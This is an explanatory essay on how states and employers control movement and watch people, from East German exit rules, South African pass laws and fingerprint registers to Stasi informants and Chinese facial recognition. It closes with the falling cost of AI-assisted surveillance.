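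A closed border can also become more expensive to enforce when life improves on the other side. *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* (2020) finds that East Germany imprisoned more people for trying to cross the border as economic opportunities in West Germany increased. In the condition above, B rose, so more people thought escape was worth the risk.

### Letting opponents go

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining or protesting "voice". In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he notes that Montesquieu and Adam Smith were glad that the wealthy could move their property abroad, because this restrained arbitrary rulers. The French statesman Turgot hoped in 1778 that easy emigration to America would force European governments to behave more justly. But emigration can also help a bad government by removing the people most likely to oppose it.

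East German leaders used emigration in this way. In 1976 the interior minister privately argued for letting out hostile and "asocial" people who kept applying to leave. Because this could encourage people to make trouble in order to get out, officials punished people for applying. They often dismissed applicants from their jobs and put them under surveillance, and they jailed some. In a random sample of 540 East Berlin applicants from the 1980s, active opponents were more likely both to get permission and to be punished for asking. Officials were more reluctant to release people with valuable skills.

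East Germany could also make money by letting people go. West Germany paid for the release of about 30,000 political prisoners between 1964 and 1988. The head of the Stasi, the East German secret police, told his colleagues that keeping such prisoners only meant feeding them.

Letting more people leave relieved some domestic pressure at first. In 1983 East Germany gave people with relatives abroad the right to apply to leave, because it needed West German loans and faced Soviet pressure over a human rights agreement. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) estimates that 65,200 more people left in the next two years than would have left at the earlier rate, using a broader count than the one in the table. Crime then fell in counties that lost many people, compared with counties that lost few.

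A few years later, attempts to cross the border illegally had risen in the same counties. Across the country, the number of people recorded for such attempts rose from about 5,000 a year before the wave to more than 13,200 a year afterward. Emigrants gave the people they left behind contacts in the West and showed them that defiance could earn a visa. One government report estimated that each person allowed to leave prompted one or two more people to apply.

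Closing the border more tightly would not necessarily have made the government safer. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak 2022) finds that people in counties with more political imprisonment began protesting earlier. The study accounts for the number of known dissidents in each county, so the result is less likely to arise from the authorities jailing more people where opposition was already strong. But places that lost more emigrants during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. This evidence supports the idea that emigration acts as a safety valve in the short run, though a government that allows a little of it may find that more people want to leave.

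Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall* recounts how Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria in September 1989. East Germany still had its fortifications, but people could now go around them, much as they had gone through Berlin before the Wall. About 344,000 people left East Germany in 1989, compared with 40,000 the year before.

Hirschman returned to the subject in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. Exit and voice had mostly worked as alternatives, but in 1989 mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought down the government. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to leave, others that they would stay and wanted reform. On the night of November 9, officials at one Berlin crossing tried to let the most aggressive people out with a stamp barring their return, but the crowd was too large and the Wall opened.

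### Exit visas, taxes and the argument about debt

Restrictions on leaving a country are much older than the Berlin Wall. *Closed Borders* (1987), a history by the political scientist Alan Dowty, traces them from the period when European rulers counted subjects as part of their wealth. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824. Most European governments relaxed such rules during the nineteenth century, and many states brought them back in the twentieth.

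The Soviet Union required people to get an exit visa before leaving the country. An official could refuse one with very little effort, and most of the burden of applying fell on the applicant. Jews who applied in the 1970s risked losing their jobs, and their children could be expelled from university. In August 1972 the government ordered emigrants with higher education to repay the cost of that education, which could come to several years' pay. It stopped collecting these payments the next year under American pressure. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied trade with communist countries to freer emigration.

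The usual defense of such a tax is that the state paid for the emigrant's training and another country will benefit. Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, demanded the equivalent of $17 billion from West Germany for lost labor, or about $6,300 for each of the 2.7 million people who left. East German officials also refused to let doctors and nurses leave, arguing that their patients would suffer.

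The argument from training costs has some force where training is expensive and few people have it, but it justifies repayment more easily than a ban. If a graduate's training cost 8,000 and she has worked for the state for eight years at 1,000 a year less than her work was worth, she has repaid the cost, ignoring interest. Syria requires engineers to work for the state for five years before leaving, which at least sets an end date. East Germany also held people on whom it had spent little, and when it dismissed trained people who applied to leave or gave them manual jobs, it wasted the training it said it wanted to protect.

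Eritrea uses exit permits to hold people for national service. The law sets the term at 18 months, but since the war with Ethiopia that began in 1998 the government has kept many conscripts for years, often in civilian jobs on farms, on building sites or in government offices. People of service age usually cannot get an exit permit until the government releases them from service. The government would find it hard to keep conscripts indefinitely at very low pay if they could go abroad. East Germany faced the same problem with conscription before 1961. When the border with Ethiopia briefly opened in September 2018, thousands of Eritreans crossed within weeks.

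### When the employer gives permission

A government can also let employers decide who leaves. Under the sponsorship system in the Gulf states, a foreign worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Some of these states also required workers to get their employer's permission to leave, and many employers kept workers' passports, often illegally. Employers who withhold permission or passports don't need their own guards, because the airport police will stop workers without the right papers.

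A worker who needs his employer's permission to leave the country can't easily recover unpaid wages by threatening to go home. If he complains, the employer can refuse to sign the exit permit, so the worker may give up some of the money in return for permission to leave. The permit requirement is therefore useful to the employer even if the worker eventually goes home.

Qatar ended exit permits for most workers in 2018, although employers could still require approval for up to 5 percent of their staff. In 2020 it extended the change to domestic workers, who have to give notice before leaving, and to most other workers the first law had left out. Later that year it abolished the rule that workers needed their employer's consent to change jobs. The freedom to change jobs matters because a worker who can leave his employer only by going home still has a poor outside option if he has debts there.

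The best-measured case of relaxing such rules is the United Arab Emirates, which in 2011 let migrant workers change jobs without their employer's consent once their contracts ended. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that the earnings of workers already in the country rose by about 10 percent. More of them changed employers, but fewer left the country, so firms kept more of their workers. Firms also hired fewer new migrants and paid them less, so some of the gain came at the expense of people who had not yet arrived. The study concerns permission to change jobs, not permission to leave the country, but it shows that a better outside option can raise pay even when most workers stay with their employer.

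### Permission by app

About 79 percent of autocracies restrict foreign travel in some way, compared with 4 percent of democracies, according to figures cited in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*. Few of these autocracies need anything like the Berlin Wall. Computers have made it much cheaper to decide who may leave and to check that decision at the border.

In East Germany, an application to leave went from the local council through several levels of the Stasi, and after 1983 it could succeed only if the head of the Stasi approved it. In 1988 the leadership considered a plan to computerize passport checks and replace the border fences with infrared barriers and vibration detectors, but the state collapsed before the plan was carried out.

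Saudi Arabia's government app, Absher, let men use a phone to permit or forbid trips by their wives and daughters. In 2019 the government dropped the permission requirement for women over 21 but kept the app. In July 2025 Kuwait began requiring foreign employees of private companies to get their employer's approval, which they apply for online, before leaving the country. A 2023 Russian law bars a man from leaving the country once an electronic draft summons counts as delivered.

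Online exit permit systems lower the cost of stopping particular people from leaving without closing the border to everyone else. A government that needs tourists, trade and foreign workers can let millions travel while it stops a conscript, a critic or an employee whose boss has not approved the trip. It can also cancel a ban in seconds, so it can easily use permission to travel as a reward. Online permits do not replace guards along an open land border, however, because people who can walk across unnoticed have no reason to apply for one.

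## Passes, registers and fingerprints as means of controlling workers

Exit controls work best at airports and border posts, where officials can check every traveler. Controlling where people live and work inside a country is harder, because officials have to check people on roads, in workplaces and at home, and have usually never met them. An identity document lets an official find out who a stranger is, whom they work for and whether they are allowed to be there. This once required a neighbor or employer who knew the person.

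Such systems have up to five steps, and people have found ways around each of them.

| Step | What happens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enroll | An official records a name, description or fingerprints | People give false names, enroll twice or stay away |
| Issue | An office or owner hands out a document | Clerks sell documents and forgers make their own |
| Check | An officer or employer compares the document with its holder | People borrow documents, and officers take bribes or barely look |
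| Look up | A clerk compares the document with the office's records | Files go missing or fall months behind |
| Punish | A court, officer or employer imposes a penalty | Employers who need workers ignore the rules |

Let s be the chance that an officer stops someone who lacks permission, d the chance that the check or lookup then exposes them, and r the chance that punishment follows. The detection probability in the deterrence condition is then

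p = s × d × r.

If s is 0.5, d is 0.8 and r is 0.9, then p is 0.36. If good forgeries cut d to 0.4, p falls to 0.18, and the police can restore it only by stopping twice as many people, many of whom will have valid papers.

### Passes, badges and the worker's book

*Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population* (Savage, 1984) traces South Africa's pass laws to 1760, when slaves in the Cape began to need passes to travel between town and country. In the American South, an owner wrote a note specifying where a slave could go, and slave patrols checked it. A note cost almost nothing to issue, but anyone who could write could forge one. Frederick Douglass, then enslaved in Maryland, forged passes for himself and several companions in 1836, but someone betrayed their plan. Two years later he escaped by train with a free Black sailor's papers. The description in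 them did not fit him, but the conductor only glanced at it.

Charleston, South Carolina, used metal badges for slaves whose owners hired them out. Searchable Museum's *Slavery and Freedom in Charleston* describes badges stamped with the city's name, a number, an occupation and the year. Owners had to buy new ones each year. According to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Badges*, up to a quarter of the city's slaves wore them in some years, and the sales brought the city considerable income.

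The fee depended on the trade. The Bright Continent's *Charleston Badges* (2023) reports that in 1800 a fisherman's badge cost $1 a year and a street seller's $6. The seller's fee rose to $15 in 1806 and fell to $5 by 1813. The city kept changing the badges' shape so that old ones would stand out and owners would have to pay, but white people counterfeited them. A badge also carried no description of its wearer, so someone else could wear it. College of Charleston's *I am interested in slave badges/tags, do you have any information?* explains that free Black people had to register and wear a badge of their own. An officer could therefore treat any Black person without a badge as a suspect.

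France applied a similar idea to free workers. From 1803 a worker had to carry a *livret*, a small book in which each employer recorded when he arrived and left. The police could treat a worker who traveled without one as a vagrant. Employers at first kept the book while the worker was with them, and could record in it any wages they had advanced. The next employer had to hold back part of the worker's pay until the debt was repaid. This made it safer to lend to workers, and harder for a worker in debt to leave.

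The livret was cheap, and an 1854 law capped its price at 25 centimes. But a worker who wanted to escape a debt could say he had lost his livret and ask for another, and many employers hired people without one. France abolished the requirement in 1890.

### Fingerprints and the gold mines

Fingerprints seemed to offer a form of identification that nobody could lend or lose. Their modern use began in Bengal in 1858, when William Herschel, a British official, contracted with a supplier named Rajyadhar Konai for 2,000 maunds (about 75 metric tons) of road material. In *The Origin of Finger-Printing* (Herschel 1916), he recalls inking Konai's hand and pressing it on the contract to frighten him out of denying his signature.

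By 1877 Herschel was fingerprinting people who registered deeds or drew pensions, as well as prisoners, who sometimes paid substitutes to serve their sentences. The ink was ordinary seed oil and lampblack. One man later cut off the ends of his fingers to disown a deed, but the court did not believe his claim that it was an accident.

Herschel could compare two prints to check that a person was who he claimed to be. Identifying someone who concealed his name was much harder, because a clerk might have to search the entire collection. In the 1890s Azizul Haque and Chandra Bose, who worked under Edward Henry of the Bengal police, devised a filing system that made this easier. A clerk noted which of the ten fingers had a whorl, a roughly circular pattern. This sorted the sets of prints into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 main groups, and further details of the patterns divided these into smaller ones. The clerk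 then searched only the matching group.

Officials in South Africa used this system on Chinese men whom the gold mines around Johannesburg recruited from 1904. As the historian Breckenridge recounts in *Flesh Made Words*, they had first tried photographs and body measurements, but neither worked. Within a year they had 13,000 sets of fingerprints, and five people ran the register. Workers swapped passports, gave false names and sometimes mutilated their fingers. Even so, in 1906 the office identified 12,000 men leaving prison and 15,000 appearing in court. Breckenridge agrees that the system worked, but finds that officials made mistakes, particularly in the first year, although they later boasted that they had never mistaken one man for another.

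The fingerprint register worked because it covered all 70,000 Chinese workers. Officials also tied it to the mines' wage bills, so a mine had to keep paying ten shillings a month on a dead man's account until it sent in prints that proved who had died.

African miners were far more numerous and arrived by many routes. From 1909 officials planned to hold men who applied for work around Johannesburg in a compound for six days, so that the mines could look for deserters among them. But the mines usually took longer than that to notice that a man had deserted and find his prints. Breckenridge reports that 17,000 men deserted in 1911 and officials recaptured 4,000. He also puts yearly desertions at 1 to 3 percent of about 200,000 workers, or at most 6,000, so the total is uncertain. The mines held another 500,000 sets of prints, but filed them by pass number or name, so a man's old prints were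 almost impossible to find once he had a new name and number.

In 1912 the police proposed a single fingerprint register covering nearly every African in South Africa. Edward Wilson, the chief pass officer in Johannesburg, calculated that it would need about 20 million records. In a collection of 100,000, the most common fingerprint groups already held several hundred sets of prints. At the same rate, a group with 300 sets would grow to 60,000 in a register of 20 million. One pattern common among African workers, simple arches on all ten fingers, could not be subdivided. The government dropped the idea for almost four decades.

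### The South African reference book

A. J. Turton, an official in the Native Affairs Department, revived the universal register in 1950 as a way to save money. His minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, made it law in 1952 (Breckenridge 2014, *Biometric State*). A single reference book, which the people who had to carry it called the *dompas*, or stupid pass, would replace 28 documents. It recorded where its holder could live and work, who employed him and whether he had paid his taxes. A bureau in Pretoria would keep a card and fingerprints for every African adult, with each clerk in charge of 60,000 cards.

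From March 1953, teams of officials went from factory to factory, registering 80,000 workers a month at their peak. Workers had to pay overdue taxes before they could get a book. This brought in about £500,000 a year in extra revenue, and the department's head concluded that the system cost nothing. The police liked it because they could look through one book instead of questioning people about several documents. The newspaper article *Where's Your Pass?* quotes the law as letting any authorized officer demand the book "at any time".

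The bureau's fingerprint lookup failed almost immediately. By March 1955 the bureau had collected over 1.2 million sets of fingerprints but classified only 300,000, about as many as its fingerprint staff of 130 could classify in a year. At that rate, classifying the prints of the country's 2.5 million African men and a similar number of women would have taken almost 16 years, without counting anyone who turned 16 in the meantime. The work was tedious and badly paid, and of the 96 people the bureau hired for training in 1954, only 12 stayed.

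Until clerks had classified the prints, they could not tell whether an applicant already had a book, and some people obtained as many as nine. Others took pages with useful stamps out of one book and pasted them into another. Government scientists had declared the laminated identity card tamper-proof after boiling and steaming it, but a member of the fingerprint staff took one apart with steam. In 1954 a court convicted a man named Government Hootman of having no pass, although he had an impressive fake that he believed was real.

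By December 1955 the records of taxes and movements were nine months out of date. Police headquarters later repeatedly told officers to stop asking the bureau to find missing suspects. Breckenridge concludes that historians who describe apartheid as a successful surveillance state have accepted its officials' claims.

The books nevertheless gave employers more power, because a stamp restricted a worker without any action by officials in Pretoria. Farm laborers needed their employer's written consent to cancel a stamp that tied them to farm work. Many women could stay in a city only if an employer signed their book, and in 1959 Johannesburg for the first time reported no shortage of domestic servants. Both groups had worse alternatives to their current jobs once they needed an employer's permission to look for other work or stay in town.

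The state made up for the failed register by stopping and arresting more people. By mid-1962, police were making 49,000 arrests a month under the pass laws. In terms of the formula, d was low, so the state raised s. Breckenridge also argues that the register's failure led Verwoerd in 1959 to plan separate governments for the "homelands", rural territories to which the state confined much of the Black population. He points out that this decision came before the 1960 protests and massacre at Sharpeville, which other historians use to explain it. The dates weaken their explanation, but are only weak evidence that the register's failure caused the decision.

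### What the arrests show

Savage counts 17,252,146 prosecutions under the pass laws and related controls between 1916 and 1982. This is the number of cases rather than people, since the police could prosecute the same person many times.

| Period | Average prosecutions a year |
|---|---|
| 1916–1920 | 32,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 150,500 |
| 1951–1955 | 324,900 |
| 1961–1965 | 370,700 |
| 1965–1970 | 621,600 |
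| 1975–1980 | 299,100 |
| 1980–1982 | 193,500 |

The peak was 693,661 in 1967/68, about 1,900 a day. The police figure of 49,000 arrests a month in 1962 would come to 588,000 a year, far above the average for that period. The police may have counted more kinds of offense, or 1962 may have been an unusually harsh year.

The fall in prosecutions after 1968 does not show that the state had relaxed its control, because officials could expel people from cities without prosecuting them. In 1981 they deported 3,666 people from Cape Town as foreigners, because South Africa had declared the Transkei homeland independent and made these people citizens of it. Savage also cites the minutes of a 1974 meeting at which officials agreed to manipulate some of the figures.

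Tax collection is a clearer case of control that came to need fewer prosecutions. The number of people prosecuted for failing to produce a tax receipt fell from 243,437 in 1967/68 to 23,402 in 1978/79. Savage attributes the drop to employers deducting the tax from pay, which left workers little chance to avoid it.

South Africa repealed the pass laws in 1986. By then they had become increasingly expensive and ineffective, according to Overcoming Apartheid.

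### Registration as a condition for food and housing

Police have to go out and find people to check, but people come to ration counters and housing offices on their own. A government that controls food and housing can therefore enforce residence rules with fewer patrols.

The Soviet Union introduced internal passports in December 1932, during a famine. City residents over 16 had to carry one and register their address with the police. People without registration had trouble getting housing or a regular job. Most collective farmers received no passport, so they could not legally settle in a city, though farms and village councils could let them leave for temporary work. Farms could therefore offer their members less and still keep them. Many left anyway. Young men stayed away after military service, factory recruiters arranged papers for workers they needed, and some people bribed officials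 or married city residents. The government did not begin issuing passports to collective farmers in general until 1976.

In 1958, China's government extended household registration to the whole country. The system assigned each household to a place and classified it as agricultural or non-agricultural. City households received grain rations, and a villager who moved without permission had little legal way to buy food. Once grain was sold freely at markets in the 1980s, villagers could feed themselves in the cities, and migration grew enormously even though the registration system remained. Until 2003, police could still detain migrants who lacked the right permits and send them home. In many large cities, migrants without local registration still have less access to schools and public services. They can leave their jobs, but this reduced access can make it harder for them to hold out for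 better ones.

### Papers that work for the worker

A record of who worked for whom also helps a worker who has not been paid. Before the reference book was introduced, an official in Durban handled 200 to 300 complaints a month from African workers who said their employers had broken their contracts. He could settle these disputes easily because his office had registered the terms. The new book left the terms out, and when he objected, the bureau replied that this saved labor and paperwork. Breckenridge also shows that the bureau's backlog delayed both the list of Africans entitled to vote for a handful of senators and the files used to decide compensation for miners with silicosis, a deadly lung disease.

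Two large randomized experiments in India, by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, show that the effects of fingerprint identification depend heavily on a program's rules. In Andhra Pradesh, workers on a public employment program received their wages faster through fingerprint-linked cards, and officials stole less of the money. In Jharkhand, the state required people to prove their identity by fingerprint to collect subsidized food. The requirement alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not previously linked an ID to their ration account lost about 10 percent of their benefits. Andhra Pradesh had continued to pay people who had no card, so a missing record did less harm there.

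Because people need papers to claim their rights, taking the papers away is a cheap form of coercion. Solomon Northup, a free Black man from New York, was carrying proof of his freedom when kidnappers drugged him in Washington in 1841. The papers disappeared, and he spent twelve years in slavery. The International Labour Organization lists withholding identity documents as an indicator of forced labor. Managers of online scam compounds in Myanmar commonly take the passports of people they have lured there with false job offers. When militias released thousands of these workers near the Thai border in early 2025, many had to wait weeks for their embassies to confirm who they were.

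### Checks by phone and face

Software can now search millions of fingerprints or faces without a clerk to classify them, which removes the bottleneck that defeated the bureau in Pretoria. Phones have also made it cheap to repeat a check during the workday. Delivery companies ask couriers to photograph themselves, and software compares the photograph with the picture on the account. The companies want to stop couriers from renting their accounts to people who have no right to work. Those people use someone else's identity, as Douglass did when he borrowed a sailor's papers. In mid-2025 Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats agreed with the British government to make these checks more often. A law passed that December extends the duty to check workers' status to companies that use gig workers.

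A borrower can pass a predictable check by meeting the account's owner at the right time. If checks come at random and the owner is nearby for a quarter of each shift, the borrower has a 25 percent chance of passing one check, but only about a 1.6 percent chance of passing three. More frequent checks also increase the chance that the software rejects the right person. If it rejects one genuine photograph in 1,000, a courier who faces three checks a day for 250 days has about a 53 percent chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, lost his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the software failed to match his face, and received a settlement in 2024.

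The people who run the checks can also evade them. Supervisors on India's rural employment program had to upload two photographs of their workers each day. In July 2025 the ministry complained that some had uploaded irrelevant pictures or photographs of other photographs. Later that year it began matching workers' faces against their identity records.

Employers who house migrant workers in camps can put fingerprint or face readers at the gate. Even if the readers were installed to keep outsiders out, a manager can use them to find out the same evening who has not come back. The Johannesburg mines took more than six days to find this out. The manager would still need guards, or police willing to help, to bring a missing worker back.

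## The falling cost of watching citizens, from informants to software

A register or a face scanner at a gate shows where a person is, but a government that fears opposition also wants to know what people say in private. For most of history, governments could learn this only from informants. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on them more heavily than almost any other government agency.

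The Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees in 1988, about one for every 180 residents, according to BStU, the agency that looked after its files. It also had 189,000 informants, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbors and friends. Staff opened mail, listened to phone calls and searched apartments while the occupants were out. The surviving files fill more than 111 kilometers of shelves, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Tasks and Structure*. There were about 41 million index cards, or two and a half for each resident, according to visitBerlin.

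Informants were cheap, but managing them took a lot of staff time. The Stasi chose them, usually turned away volunteers, and had an officer meet each one regularly in secret. It had only about two informants for every employee, though many employees did other work, such as guarding leaders and checking passports. Punishment often cost the state little. Officials could refuse a suspect a university place or a promotion, and the Stasi spread damaging, partly true stories about people.

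### What the Stasi cost the people it watched

Surveillance also harmed the people being watched, and the harm lasted long after the Stasi closed. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimate this harm from differences between Stasi districts. The central government made nearly all policy in East Germany, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory. Neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore be alike in most ways and still have different numbers of informants.

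A county might also have had more informants because of its own history, for example if its residents had long distrusted the authorities. To reduce this problem, Lichter and colleagues use only the part of each county's informant numbers that they can predict from the rest of its district. They then use surveys up to 2010 to follow people who lived in these counties in 1989.

On average, 0.38 percent of a county's residents were informants of the main type. A typical difference between counties (one standard deviation) was 0.14 percentage points, or 1.4 more informants per 1,000 residents. It had these effects:

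| Outcome after reunification | Effect of 1.4 more informants per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | down 0.10 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | down 4.5 percentage points |
| Share of time unemployed | up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | down 1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | down about €84 |

The loss of income is about what a person would lose from 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and people from heavily watched counties did get less education. Counties that later had more informants did not differ noticeably in voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment before the Second World War, but that comparison uses only 102 county observations and could have missed moderate differences.

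The effect on income seems too large for informants alone to have caused. If half of 1,000 residents have jobs and each loses €84 a month, together they lose €42,000 a month, or €30,000 for each additional informant. The number of informants more plausibly reflects how hard the local Stasi pressed people in general, which is also how Lichter and colleagues interpret it.

Software might cause less distrust between people than informants did. Informants made people distrust each other partly because any friend could be one, and a camera gives nobody a reason to suspect a friend. The East German evidence can't show whether software does less damage, because it only compares places with more informants to places with fewer.

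### The price of following one person

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Jones* that the police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for weeks took so many agents that the police rarely did it. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated how much each method cost.

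| Method | Per hour, for one day | Per hour, for 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, unnoticed | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, unnoticed | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25–5.21 | $0.04–4.17 | $30–2,800 |

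An FBI agent costs about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Using a radio beeper requires fewer agents than following a suspect with five cars, but two agents still have to drive within a few miles of the suspect. A GPS tracker costs $200 for the four hours agents spend installing and removing it, plus $40 a month for a subscription. Tracking the same car for a second month therefore adds only $40, while following it with five cars for a second month costs as much as the first.

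Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new surveillance method as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. GPS tracking easily meets this threshold and the beeper does not, which matches how the Supreme Court ruled on each.

These prices exclude equipment and analysts' time. Once location data became cheap to collect, studying it became the main expense. An analyst paid $50 an hour who spent half an hour a day on the tracker's data would add $700 over the 28 days, almost three times the cost of the tracking itself.

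Software has now cut that expense too. In 2025 OpenAI charged about $0.003 a minute for its cheaper speech transcription model, or 18 cents an hour. The Stasi recorded about two million phone calls, according to figures that Lichter and colleagues cite. If the calls lasted five minutes on average, paying agents $50 an hour to listen to them all would cost $8.3 million. The software would transcribe them for $30,000, though someone or something would still have to read the transcripts.

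Video costs more to analyze because cameras record continuously. Suppose a model examines one frame every ten seconds, each frame counts as 1,000 tokens (the units AI companies charge for), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Watching one camera would then cost 86 cents a day, or about $315 a year. An agent who could watch 20 screens at once would cost about $21,900 a year per camera. China has more than 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), so analyzing all of them would cost around $190 billion a year even at the lower price. A government would still have to choose which cameras to analyze, or examine fewer frames and miss brief events.

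### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether such software helps a government control people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, the police and other security agencies bought from firms that make facial-recognition software. The average prefecture, an administrative area usually centered on a city, had 2.4 incidents every three months. Only a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

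Chinese security agencies bought more facial recognition software after local unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because a booming city might have both more unrest and more money for software, Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest predicted by the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest that day, but it gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy software months later. The researchers used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, particularly on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Weather-predicted unrest raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

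The researchers tested whether weather that favors unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more surveillance software. Simply comparing prefectures with more and less software would not have isolated its effect, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. With one standard deviation more software, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller, so weather that would otherwise have added four incidents would add about three.

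Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition software made no clear difference, nor did such software when bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside the security services. If well-run cities simply had both more technology and less unrest, these other purchases should have appeared to reduce unrest too.

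The result is less certain than the one on purchases. The estimate that software reduces the effect of weather by a quarter is only marginally significant in two of its four versions. The weather is random, but the police chose where to put the software, so something else about those places could explain part of the difference. Censors could also have kept some unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues find similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically sensitive they are, so censorship is unlikely to account for the whole result. They caution that their findings don't mean China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

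One study found that police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The software seems to have replaced some patrol officers while creating work for people who could interpret its output. But a department can hire fewer people and still grow, and the study did not count informants or neighborhood officials.

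These purchases may also have made later surveillance cheaper or better. Two years after winning a first security contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were about three times as likely to start exporting as firms whose first contract was with another part of the government. Exports were still rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 firms.

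### China's human watchers

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that labor and organization matter more than technology in China's surveillance. For *The Sentinel State* (2024), he collected figures from local government yearbooks. He says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match the Stasi's ratio of staff to population. It has only about 2 million uniformed police.

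Pei attributes the difference to the Communist Party's ability to give surveillance work to people outside the secret police. Party committees at every level coordinate the work, and universities, neighborhood committees and state companies do much of the watching. He estimates that between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as general informants, mostly without pay. About 1.1 percent of East Germans informed for the Stasi. China therefore seems to have saved more on professional police than on informants.

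Local governments also keep lists of people to watch, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Pei estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are listed. Local officials and informants have to check in person where these people are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the national legislature's yearly session, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target, the same number as in Bankston and Soltani's covert team. Assigning such a team to each of 1 percent of ten million listed people would take half a million watchers.

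Pei calls his estimate of the number of informants rough, and it tells us little about how much they do, since someone who reports once a year counts as much as someone who reports every week. He also notes that outsiders know what equipment China has bought but very little about how it works in practice. That uncertainty limits both his argument and the findings on facial recognition.

The two accounts are compatible. Beraja and colleagues estimate the effect of adding more software in places that already have police and informants, while Pei describes those people and their organizations. Software could reduce unrest by a quarter in bad weather even if people still did most of the surveillance.

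### Whether machines replace the watchers

Suppose it takes five people to follow one suspect without technology, and cameras and phone data let one analyst track twenty. A force of 1,000 could follow 200 people without the technology and 20,000 with it. A government that wants to watch only 2,000 people can then cut the force to 100, while one that wants to watch 100,000 needs to expand it to 5,000. Software that saves labor on each person watched can therefore reduce or increase the total number of watchers.

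The Chinese hiring figures suggest that the police needed fewer new recruits overall but more analysts. Informants are harder to replace with software because they report conversations and plans that a street camera can't record, and because people can avoid cameras with a mask and phone tracking by leaving the phone at home. Software might make informants more useful, for instance by comparing their reports or showing an officer whom to ask about a suspect.

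Surveillance equipment also needs workers to maintain it. Pei notes that facial-recognition cameras need constant cleaning and data networks need repairs. Local governments pay for about 85 percent of domestic security in China, so a city that runs short of money may let its equipment deteriorate.

He thinks a country that imports Chinese equipment will be able to watch people more closely, but not as closely as China does, because it can't import the party and its unpaid informants. If so, the same cameras would be less useful to a government with few people to follow up on what they show.

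### Software that reads and summarizes

Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, can do some of the work that once required an informant or an analyst. In *AI and Spying* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where they went and whom they met, while one who spies on them also reports what they said. Computers made mass surveillance possible years ago. Schneier expects AI to make mass spying possible too, because software can now summarize conversations that nobody has time to listen to.

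*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can also link pseudonymous accounts to each other and to real people at scale, and advises users not to rely on a pseudonym for protection. The tests needed accounts whose owners were already known, so they can't show how well the method works on people who have never revealed who they are.

AI agents can plan and carry out a search by themselves. According to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US*, they could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts. Facial recognition in China increased the share of desk workers among police recruits. If agents can do the desk work too, later purchases of surveillance technology might instead reduce the number of analysts.

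Democracies can use the same tools. During the Vietnam War, the US Army had about 1,500 agents watching civilians and kept files on some 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Today the government can buy data on Americans from commercial brokers and have a language model assemble the files. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks for any "lawful operational use".

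An earlier contract between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon prohibited the use of Anthropic's model for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused to accept such limits and declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. One of its researchers wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that both sides understood the agreement to rule out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data the government buys.

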